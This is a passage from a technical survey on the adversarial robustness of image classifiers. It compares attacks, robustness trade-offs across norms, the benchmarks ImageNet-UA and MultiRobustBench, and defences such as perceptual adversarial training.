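More restarts don't solve the problem. Croce, Rauber and Hein used a different kind of attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the space of images divides into regions where the network is exactly linear. Within each region, a program can solve for the smallest successful perturbation. The attack does this for hundreds of regions near the decision boundary and keeps the best result. At an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, the three MNIST models scored as follows.

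| Training | PGD, one run | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Region-by-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 69.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |

PGD works well on the ℓ2-trained model, where 10,000 restarts slightly beat the new attack. On the ℓ∞-trained model from Mądry's group, PGD falls 50 points short of the new attack even with 10,000 restarts. Anyone who relied on single PGD runs would conclude that ℓ∞ training gives better ℓ2 robustness than ℓ2 training.

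Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure to gradient masking in the model's first layer. Some filters in this layer output zero until a pixel value passes 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.3 can never switch these filters on by changing a black pixel. The loss is smooth for this attacker, and PGD handles it well. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 2 can push up to 44 black pixels past the threshold. But the filters have zero slope at the starting point, so PGD can't use the gradient to choose which pixels to change.

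Their own tests, also at an ℓ2 radius of 2, gave the same false ranking. Under PGD, an ℓ∞-trained model scored 78.1% and an ℓ2-trained model 74.7%, but under all the ℓ2 attacks together, they scored 11.3% and 71.8%.

MNIST is unusually prone to this failure because its pixels are nearly all black or white. But Croce, Rauber and Hein found that ℓ2 PGD with 10,000 restarts also overestimated accuracy on CIFAR-10, by up to 20.4 points relative to the best attack they ran. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a minimal perturbation, was always within 1.8 points of the best attack on CIFAR-10, but it also failed on MNIST, by about 60 points in the worst case. They observe that gradient-based ℓ2 attacks do especially badly against ℓ∞-trained models, the models papers most often test in ℓ2 as evidence of wider robustness. A high ℓ2 score under PGD-50 therefore needs a check with an attack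 that doesn't follow the gradient.

### Must robustness in one norm cost robustness in another?

When the attacks do work, models trained in one norm often turn out to be weak in another. Tramèr and Boneh asked whether this weakness is avoidable. They call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than guessing when its error is averaged over both. They prove that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations are mutually exclusive for an artificial problem with two labels:

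- the label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability;
- one strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ (at least one half) and −y otherwise;
- d weak features are independent and normally distributed, with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

The sum of the weak features can predict the label well, even though each feature alone gives almost no information about it. With α = 2, the sign of the sum gives the correct label about 98% of the time.

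The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attackers threaten different features. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 2η can shift every weak feature from mean yη to −yη, so that all of them point to the wrong label. With α = 2 and 3,072 weak features, this radius is only 0.07, too small to change x₀ much. An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2 can turn x₀ from +1 to −1, but would need a radius of about 222 to shift all the weak features in the same way.

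A classifier that uses only x₀ therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker, and one that uses only the weak features resists the ℓ1 attacker. The proof that no classifier can resist both is short. Suppose the true label is +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker flips the weak features. The classifier then receives a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. Now suppose the true label is −1 and the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature. The classifier again receives a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. The two cases have the same distribution, so the classifier answers +1 with the same probability, p, in both. It is correct with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. The same argument works with the labels swapped, so

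accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack + accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = 1

The average accuracy under these two attacks is exactly one half, and stronger attacks can only lower it. This holds for every classifier, whatever its size or training.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. For shifts of up to three pixels, they estimate that a separate classifier for each attack could keep its error below 10%, while any single classifier would have an average error of at least about 42.5% over both attacks.

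These theorems apply only to the artificial distribution, which Tramèr and Boneh say is much simpler than real data. They also mention earlier proofs of trade-offs for data on two concentric spheres and for linear classifiers. Their suggestion that real networks pick up superficial patterns with similar properties is a hypothesis. The strict version of the trade-off may not apply to photographs, because the attacked inputs in the artificial problem are ambiguous to any observer. If people can still recognise a photograph after either kind of change, as researchers assume when they choose small radii, then at least one classifier, human vision, is not subject to the trade-off.

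### How large is the trade-off on real images?

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models on ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 4/255, on ℓ1 attacks with a radius of 2,000/255 (about 7.8), and on both. They combined the attacks in two ways. The "max" strategy runs an attack in each norm and trains on whichever adversarial example has the higher loss. The "avg" strategy trains on both examples.

The last column of the table gives union accuracy, the share of images that survive every attack in the set, counted image by image.

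| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Union accuracy can't be higher than the lowest accuracy in any one norm. A single model that matched each specialist in its own norm could reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The "max" model fell 5 points short of that. This is a real loss, but far smaller than if robustness in the different norms were mutually exclusive, in which case the model would do no better than guessing on average.

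If a paper reports only the accuracy in each norm, readers can't work out the union accuracy. For the "max" model, 65.7% in ℓ∞ and 62.5% in ℓ1 are consistent with any union accuracy from 28.2% to 62.5%, depending on how often the two attacks fool the model on the same images. The actual union accuracy is near the top of this range, so most images that survive one attack also survive the other.

On MNIST, with three norms, the "max" model reached a union accuracy of 52.4%, while the specialists' scores would have allowed up to 71.8%. Part of that gap comes from gradient masking: the model learned threshold filters that made the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in its training miss adversarial examples, so it never became truly robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. The MNIST result is therefore weaker evidence of an unavoidable trade-off than it seems.

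A union also leaves out attackers who mix norms. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use part of the budget in ℓ∞ and the rest in ℓ1 on the same image. For a linear classifier this gives no advantage, because the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects. On CIFAR-10 the mixed attack lowered the "max" model's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, which they consider consistent with the linear prediction. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts did more damage, lowering the accuracy of a model trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%.

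### Training on a union of norms

The "max" strategy attacks in each norm separately, so no single run searches the whole union. Maini and colleagues proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which combines the norms within one run. At each step, the attack computes an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 step from the current perturbation, each with its own projection. It keeps the result with the highest loss and continues from there, so it can switch norms many times.

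They tested their CIFAR-10 models with a range of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, at the same three radii as before.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| "Max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
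| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD's ℓ∞ accuracy was only 2.7 points lower than the ℓ∞ specialist's, and its union accuracy was three times as high. Its ℓ2 accuracy was also slightly higher than the ℓ2 specialist's. Much of the apparent trade-off in the "max" and "avg" models therefore came from the training method.

On MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg". On CIFAR-10, "avg" did better than "max". The two simpler strategies were also hard to tune. Only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for "max" on MNIST gave more than 40%, while about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%.

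Training on several norms with "max" or "avg" takes more computation, because both need a full attack in every norm for each batch of images. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a study of a newer training algorithm, avoids the extra computation by picking one norm at random for each batch.

Recent methods have improved on MSD, but union accuracy is still low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its union accuracy is 18.23% when the attacker can choose among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures are 39.65% and 35.84%.

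Union accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on every radius in the set. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty on the statistics of a network's weights during training, reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for two sets of radii. One set has 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The other has 2/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. In the second set, an ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so the whole ℓ∞ ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball. Testing in ℓ∞ can then reveal that the ℓ2 attack was weak, but it adds no new perturbations.

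## What have unseen-attack benchmarks found?

Benchmarks for unseen attacks use a set of attacks and radii fixed in advance, so that readers can compare defences from different papers. Results from two versions of ImageNet-UA and a separate benchmark, MultiRobustBench, show that training against one kind of attack gives little protection against many others. The benchmarks' scores measure different things, though, so the top model on one can rank lower on another.

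### Radii for attacks with different units

A benchmark that combines fog, warping and ℓ∞ attacks needs a radius for each, but the radii are measured in unrelated units. In the first ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues matched attacks by how well a model can resist each one after training against it. They used ResNet-50, a common type of network, and ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. Their public code includes ten attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, three that alter the numbers JPEG compression stores, warping, fog, snow, and a textured pattern called Gabor noise.

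ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that models trained against attack type A achieved under that attack at radius ε. The six ℓ∞ radii double from 1/255 to 32/255. For every other attack, Kang and colleagues chose six radii with roughly the same ATA values as the ℓ∞ radii. They explain that they calibrated on models trained against the attacks because an attack uses a large budget only against a strong defence. An undefended model fails after a tiny change, so it reveals little about how strong the attack can be.

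The table shows ATA values for four of the attacks, from the smallest radius to the largest.

| Attack | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% |
| JPEG (ℓ∞ version) | 85.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 72.8% | 34.8% | 1.1% |
| Warping | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| Fog | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% |

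The match is close at small radii and poor at the largest. A model trained on fog keeps 64.7% accuracy against the thickest fog in the benchmark, while the strongest JPEG attack reduces accuracy to almost zero.

### The UAR score

Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) divides a model's total accuracy over the six radii by the total ATA:

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

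A UAR score near 100 means model M resists attack A about as well as models trained on A. The mean UAR over several attack types is called mUAR.

A model can have a UAR of nearly 70 even if it fails on every image at half the radii. Suppose it matches the ATA values for ℓ∞ at the three smallest radii and fails on every image at the three largest. Its accuracies add up to 242.9 and the six ATA values to 362.8, so its UAR is 67.0. The same pattern gives 69.5 for JPEG but 55.3 for fog, because the ATA values for fog are still high at large radii.

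When the ℓ∞ training radius rose from 4/255 to 16/255, models' UAR for ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but their average score, mUAR, fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Kang and colleagues conclude from results like this that robustness to a known attack can reduce robustness to unseen ones. As in their transfer study, stronger training on warps also reduced ℓ∞ robustness, with UAR for ℓ∞ falling from 37 to 31 as the training radius for warps rose from 2 to 8.

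The effect isn't universal. Quadrupling the radius in ℓ1 training raised UAR against ℓ1 attacks from 70 to 87 and against ℓ∞ attacks from 50 to 59. Training on ℓ2 attacks gave an mUAR of 50.7, which was higher than either ℓ∞ model's but about half the score of separate models trained on each attack.

Joint training on two kinds of attack reached only 50.9. One reason is that joint training at large radii overfitted badly. A network trained on both ℓ∞ attacks (radius 8/255) and warps (radius 4) scored 90% against ℓ∞ and 89% against warps on its training images, but 35% and 74% on new images. With a different random seed, the scores on new images were 47% and 44%. Networks trained on only one of the two attacks scored 74% against ℓ∞ and 76% against warps.

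The benchmark also showed that adding more attacks doesn't always make a test more varied. Tests in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 gave very similar information about a model, and so did tests with fog, snow and Gabor noise, even though those three look quite different. Kang and colleagues suggest starting with four attacks whose results overlap less: ℓ1, warping, fog and the ℓ2 version of JPEG.

### ImageNet-UA rebuilt

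Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, rebuilt the benchmark around eighteen new attacks. With a version of the older warping attack, the suite has nineteen. All of them run PGD, but on the settings of an image effect instead of on the pixels. If A is the effect and δ its settings, the altered image is

x′ = A(x, δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The Pixel attack, for example, divides the picture into blocks, and δ controls how far each block fades towards its average colour.

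Eight core attacks count towards the main score:

- JPEG, warping, snow and Gabor noise, as in the first version;
- Pixel;
- Wood, which overlays a pattern of rings;
- Glitch, which greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar;
- Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons.

The other eleven attacks, including fog, are for tuning defences and more complete tests. Each attack has three distortion levels instead of six radii. The main score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is the plain average of accuracy under the eight core attacks at the medium level. The calculation uses no reference model.

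Kaufmann and colleagues checked that people could still recognise the attacked images, using a multiple-choice test with a majority vote among four raters. People labelled 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked images correctly. Glitch was the clear exception, with 80.2% labelled correctly and 16.0% judged corrupted or ambiguous, so some of a model's errors on Glitch may be reasonable. The best of the ten models in the main comparison scored 23.8%, still far below human accuracy.

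The strength of these attacks depends heavily on how their settings are chosen. Accuracy was 74.1% under a random search with 1,000 tries per image, but 7.2% under a gradient-based search. Using random settings can also reverse a ranking. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored higher than one trained on ℓ2 attacks when the test attacks were unoptimised (55.2 vs 43.2), but lower when they were optimised (1.6 vs 13.9). Adding random fog or snow to test images therefore can't replace a search for the worst case.

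### Good scores without adversarial training

The table shows six of the ImageNet models. The ℓ∞ column comes from PGD-50 at 4/255.

| Model and training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 attacks at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no attacks | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2 |
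| ViT-base, ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no attacks | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7 |

The size and design of a network matter at least as much as adversarial training in these results. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails on every image in the ℓ∞ test, but its UA2 score is almost twice that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Pretraining also seems to help. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from the first ConvNeXt in having a new normalisation layer and pretraining on unlabelled images, and at 198 million parameters it scored 19.1, compared with 10.6 for the older model. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in computer vision has partly carried over to unseen attacks.

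DINOv2, a large model also pretrained without labels, has the highest score, but its lead depends on a single attack, Kaleidoscope. DINOv2 scored 46.2% on that attack, compared with 8.1% for the adversarially trained ViT-base. Without Kaleidoscope, DINOv2 averages 25.1 and ViT-base averages 28.3.

PGD-50 also overstated DINOv2's ℓ∞ robustness. (One table in the paper gives the model's ℓ∞ accuracy as 27.7%, which is its UA2 score, while two others give 15.3%.) Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the test with APGD, the attack in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size.

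| Model | Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | PGD-50 | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | APGD, cross-entropy | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | APGD, cross-entropy and targeted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 | PGD-50 | 46.8% | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 | APGD, cross-entropy and targeted | 43.6% | 33.8% | 18.4% |

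DINOv2's accuracy fell to zero under the stronger attack. Its PGD results were already suspicious, because accuracy fell by only 2.3 points while the radius quadrupled. The ResNet-50 lost 3 to 6 points under the stronger attack, which is normal. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that eleven ImageNet models from *RobustBench* were 2.3 to 6.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, also at 4/255.

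This also casts doubt on DINOv2's UA2 score. The eight core attacks rely on PGD too, with 80 to 100 steps of a fixed size. Kaufmann and colleagues ran the stronger attacks only in ℓ∞, and they recommend that future work use AutoAttack for comparison instead of basic PGD. Until someone attacks DINOv2 with stronger versions of the core attacks, its score of 27.7 is an upper bound that may be far too high.

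### MultiRobustBench and the worst case

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types are ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, two kinds of JPEG attack, two kinds of warping, colour shifts, and changes limited by LPIPS. LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing a trained network's responses to them.

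Their main score, the competitiveness ratio (CR), compares a model's accuracy under each attack with the best that any model could achieve under that attack. For model h and a set K of attacks P,

average CR = 100 × average over P in K of [ acc(h, P) / acc*(P) ]

worst-case CR = 100 × minimum over P in K of [ acc(h, P) / acc*(P) ]

The best achievable accuracy, acc*(P), is unknown, so Dai and colleagues estimated it by training small ResNet-18 networks directly against each attack. If the estimate for an attack is 60% and the tested model scores 30%, the ratio is 50%.

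A model trained with extra data on attacks in three norms had the highest average CR, 67.76. The highest worst-case CR was 3.30, so for each of the 16 models at least one attack reduced accuracy to 3.3% of the reference accuracy or less.

That is worse than random guessing. A program that labeled every CIFAR-10 picture a cat would be right 10% of the time under any attack, because its answer never changes. Since the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, this program's worst-case CR would be at least 10, three times the best on the leaderboard. A high worst-case CR therefore means little unless the model is also accurate on unaltered images.

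The average looks much better because each attack has little weight in it. Dai and colleagues count the unaltered images as one more condition, which makes 181. A model that matched the reference on 171 conditions and failed completely on the other ten would have an average CR of 94.5 and a worst-case CR of 0.

The two kinds of warping did the most damage. The best CR, averaged over all attack strengths, was 38.48 for the elastic attack, the smoother kind, and 50.35 for the other. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, about 72%.

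Methods that raised the average CR often did not raise the worst-case CR. Dai and colleagues found that longer training usually raised the average but lowered the worst case. An untrained network has about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack, because its predictions are at chance level. In ℓ∞ training, most of that accuracy was lost within the first 50 passes through the data. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average CR for every type of training they tried, but lowered the worst-case CR for ℓ2 training. Small networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) generally had higher CR scores than larger ones, though larger networks often do better against a single known attack.

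The 180 attacks differed in how new they were to the top model. Its training perturbations covered 16 of the 181 conditions, including six of the 20 ℓ∞ strengths. The other 14 ℓ∞ tests used the same norm at larger radii, up to 0.1, about three times the training radius. A low CR may therefore be partly due to larger radii rather than new kinds of attack.

A weak attack can only make attack accuracy too high, but it can make CR and UAR either too high or too low, because it inflates both the tested model's accuracy and the reference. The two scores are therefore not upper bounds, though they are useful for comparing models on a common scale.

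### The stability constant

Dai and colleagues also wanted to measure whether accuracy changes smoothly between attacks of similar difficulty. They define the strength s(P) of an attack as the error of the ResNet-18 trained on it. The stability constant is then

SC = maximum of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

Here P₁ is an attack that the defence used in training, and P₂ is any attack in the benchmark whose strength is within 3 percentage points of P₁'s. Lower values are better. If a model's accuracy falls from 50% to 30% between two attacks whose strengths differ by 2 points, the ratio for that pair is 20 / 2 = 10.

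The idea is sensible, but the published values are hard to interpret. The model with the best average CR has an SC of 1,901.25. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so the two attacks that produced this value differed in strength by at most 0.053 points, or about five of the 10,000 test images. Retraining the reference networks could easily change a difference that small, and the SC with it. A large SC shows that accuracy can differ a lot between two attacks of nearly equal strength, but its exact size depends mostly on how close those strengths happen to be.

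Comparisons between models are also limited, because the attacks that can serve as P₁ depend on what the defence trained on. One model trained on no attacks had an SC of 1.75, which fell to 0 when Dai and colleagues reduced the permitted difference in strength to 1 point. They recommend comparing only models with the same kind of training.

### How the scores can disagree

UA2 averages accuracies, so a point gained on an easy attack counts as much as one on a hard attack. UAR adds up the accuracies across radii within each attack type before dividing by the reference, which gives small radii most of the weight. CR divides at each radius separately, so gaining a few points at a very large radius can raise the score as much as gaining dozens at a small one.

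An invented pair of models shows the effect, with two types of attack at two radii each.

| | Fog, medium | Fog, large | Warp, medium | Warp, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Model A | 72% | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| Model B | 56% | 20% | 22% | 2% |

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| UA2 (medium radii only) | **40.0** | 39.0 |
| mUAR | 52.8 | **58.3** |
| Average CR | **65.0** | 53.8 |
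| Worst-case CR | 20.0 | **40.0** |

Model A leads on UA2 because its 16-point advantage on medium fog outweighs its 14-point deficit on medium warps. Model B leads on mUAR because warps are harder to resist, so its 11 extra points on warps, out of a reference total of 45, count for more than A's 16 extra points on fog, out of 120. Model A leads on average CR because it matches the reference on large warps, where a 3-point difference in accuracy changes the ratio from 40 to 100. Model B leads on worst-case CR because A does so badly on medium warps.

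All of these rankings are valid. A user who expects mostly mild fog should prefer A, and one who fears medium warps should prefer B. Users can make that choice from a table of accuracy for every attack and radius, but not from a single score.

### Is ℓ2 training better than ℓ∞ training?

In both versions of ImageNet-UA, ℓ2-trained models did better against unseen attacks than ℓ∞-trained ones. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2-trained models as a strong baseline and argue that the usual focus on ℓ∞ may be misleading. On ImageNet, an ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 with 62.8% accuracy on unaltered images had a UA2 score of 12.2, while an ℓ∞-trained one with 63.9% accuracy scored 7.9.

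The evidence is weaker when broken down by attack. Of the ResNet-50 models trained at the largest radii, the ℓ2 model averaged 13.9% and the ℓ∞ model 10.0%, but the difference comes entirely from JPEG, where the ℓ2 model scored 39.7% and the ℓ∞ model 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the ℓ2 model averaged 10.2% and the ℓ∞ model 10.4%, so the ℓ2 model's advantage is better described as robustness to JPEG attacks than as robustness to unseen attacks in general.

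Results on smaller datasets are mixed.

| Dataset | ℓ2 training: radius | UA2 | ℓ∞ training: radius | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 4,800/255 | 25.0 | 8/255 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 45.8 | 8/255 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-10, second comparison | 2 | 21.4 | 8/255 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 million generated images | 0.5 | 51.2 | 4/255 | 51.5 |

ℓ∞ does much better than ℓ2 in the second CIFAR-10 comparison, but the ℓ2 figure looks doubtful. The ℓ2 model kept 95.5% accuracy on unaltered images, which is surprisingly close to an ordinary model's 95.8% after training at a radius of 2. With 50 million generated images, the difference between the norms disappears.

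MultiRobustBench provides a more direct comparison because it includes two models by Rebuffi and colleagues that used the same method and type of network. The version trained in ℓ2 ranked second on average CR, with 65.44, and the ℓ∞ version ranked seventh. But the ℓ∞ version had the best score of all 16 models on elastic warping, the attack type that did the most damage. Training in ℓ2 is a reasonable default when the future attack is unknown, but its advantage depends on which attacks the benchmark includes.

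### Newer suites

Benchmarks published since then have mostly extended testing to other tasks and other definitions of robustness. *VCR-Bench* (2026) covers video classification, with 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. It warns that attacks not adapted to a defence can overestimate robustness when the defence cleans, randomises or smooths its input. MultiRobustBench avoids much of this problem by excluding models with random outputs, zero gradients or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, but this means it can't assess such defences.

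*PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, which concerns how often random perturbations cause errors rather than whether a harmful one exists. These can differ widely. On ImageNet-UA, accuracy was 67 points higher under random search than under gradient-based search. A good probabilistic score is relevant to accidental noise but is poor evidence of safety against an attacker who can search for harmful perturbations.

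## Do defences meant for unseen attacks generalise?

Defences designed for unseen attacks often beat ordinary adversarial training on some attacks absent from training, but later tests have found serious weaknesses in several of these defences. The size of the gain depends on which attacks the designers held out. Perceptual adversarial training is the best test case because other research groups have retrained it, attacked it and replaced its parts.

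### Rejecting uncertain inputs

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz and colleagues introduced, lets the model reject inputs. During training, an attack searches for inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence, and the model learns to spread its probability more evenly over the classes as the perturbation grows. This is meant to keep confidence low for perturbations outside the training ball as well, so that a confidence threshold will reject them. The option to reject is not enough without this training, since the MNIST model in the first section could reject inputs and still failed at a radius of 0.4.

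This defence needs its own metric because it can reject inputs. Suppose it receives 100 attacked images, rejects 60, labels 30 correctly and labels 10 wrongly. Its accuracy is 30% if rejections count as errors, but its error rate on the images it accepts is 25%. A model could avoid all errors by rejecting everything, so the tester has to fix the rejection threshold in advance, at a level where the model still accepts nearly all unaltered images. The attack also has to search for wrongly labelled images that the model accepts, because a search that stops at the first wrong label will mostly find images that the model rejects. Readers can't compare the resulting figures directly with the accuracy under attack of a model that never rejects an input.

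The held-out attacks included larger ℓ∞ radii and other norms. As Dai and colleagues note, this defence was therefore tested against stronger attacks than it was trained on.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed perceptual adversarial training (PAT) in 2021. The idea is to train on a set of perturbations broad enough to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. PAT limits how different the altered image looks, using the LPIPS distance that also appears in MultiRobustBench:

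d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) lists the responses of a trained network's inner layers to image x. This distance has no simple formula for projecting an image back into the set of permitted images, so the attack used in training subtracts a penalty for distance from the loss it maximises.

The held-out attacks were ℓ∞, ℓ2, recolouring and warping. As noted in the first section, Dai and colleagues object that the perceptual attack already covered many of the perturbations these attacks can produce. If PAT models were robust to every perturbation in their training set, this overlap would explain their success against the held-out attacks.

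But PAT models are not robust even within the set of perturbations they are trained against. Dai and colleagues quote a result from the original PAT paper in which a CIFAR-10 model trained at a perceptual radius of 1 kept 9.8% accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack at half that radius. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a PAT model for ImageNet-100 at a perceptual radius of 0.5. A perceptual version of PGD fooled it on 38.5% of images, a penalty-based attack on 97.0%, and their own general-purpose optimiser on all of them. Training against a broad set of perturbations therefore guarantees very little, because what the model learns depends on which perturbations the training attack finds, and that attack evidently misses many.

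The training radius also affects which unseen attacks PAT resists. In Dai and colleagues' comparison, a CIFAR-10 model trained at a radius of 0.5 scored 38.8% against ℓ∞ attacks and 5.8% against warps. A model trained at a radius of 1 scored 28.7% against ℓ∞ attacks and 64.5% against warps. The larger radius reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 86.6% to 71.6%.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT on a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, where it had a UA2 score of 26.2. They compare this with 22.6 for norm-based training, but the ℓ2-trained ImageNet-100 model in the previous section scored 25.0, about one point below PAT.

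### Two retests that disagree

In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) trained a PAT model with the designers' public code and got much worse results. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 10.0% under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, 6.9% under AutoAttack, and 3.8% when it had to classify an image correctly under every attack in their set. They suggest the cause was their smaller network, a ResNet-18 instead of the original ResNet-50.

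Network size can't explain the whole gap. In *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) also trained a ResNet-18 with PAT, and its accuracy was 43.2% under ℓ∞ PGD with the same radius and number of steps. They had adjusted each method's training radius until accuracy on unaltered images was about 80%, so a different training radius could explain part of the gap. Readers should not treat either figure as PAT's ℓ∞ robustness until someone reruns both models under the same attacks.

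### Is the perceptual distance what helps?

Azizmalayeri and Rohban kept PAT's penalty but replaced the perceptual distance with plain ℓ2 length. Their training attack looks for

maximum over δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂ ]

The attack takes five steps, raising the penalty weight λ and shrinking the step size as it goes. Because it has no fixed radius, it makes large changes to images the model classifies confidently and almost none to images the model already gets wrong.

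On CIFAR-10 they held out recolouring, two kinds of warping, JPEG attacks, changes to a few pixels, random noise and blur. Their model averaged 55.4% on these, compared with 49.4% for PAT and 48.8% for the best norm-trained model. On ImageNet-100, where they also held out fog, snow and Gabor noise, it averaged 40.5% and PAT averaged 37.4%.

Random noise and blur aren't attacks, because they involve no search for the worst case. Without them, the CIFAR-10 averages are 54.5% and 50.2%, and the ImageNet-100 averages are 38.6% and 37.0%. The lead is smaller but remains, so PAT's results on unseen attacks may come more from the penalty than from the perceptual distance.

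Azizmalayeri and Rohban offer a theoretical reason. By the envelope theorem, λ equals the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the ℓ2 radius grows, so a model with a small λ should lose little when an attack is slightly larger than those in training. They estimated this rate at 0.38 for their model and 0.76 for PAT, which fits the theory. But an ordinary ℓ∞-trained model had a lower rate than PAT, 0.63, and averaged only 40.8% on the held-out set, so a low rate evidently isn't enough for robustness to unseen attacks.

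### The ℓ1 challenge

Liang and colleagues present the most direct challenge to PAT. They used an ℓ1 version of APGD with a radius of 1,200 to attack two ImageNet-100 models from the original PAT work, one trained with PAT and one with ℓ2 attacks, and both models had 0% accuracy under this attack.

Their explanation is that an attack can be new in name while producing the same pattern of perturbation as an old one. They describe a pattern by how widely it spreads over the image, which they measure with the ratio

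‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂

If the attack changes a single value, the ratio is 1. If it changes n values by the same amount, the ratio is √n, so a change spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image has a ratio of about 388. On 500 images, perceptual attacks produced ratios similar to those of ℓ2 attacks. Liang and colleagues suggest this is why the PAT and ℓ2-trained models had comparable accuracy against many of the attacks in the original tests. ℓ1 attacks concentrate their changes much more, and neither model had trained on that pattern.

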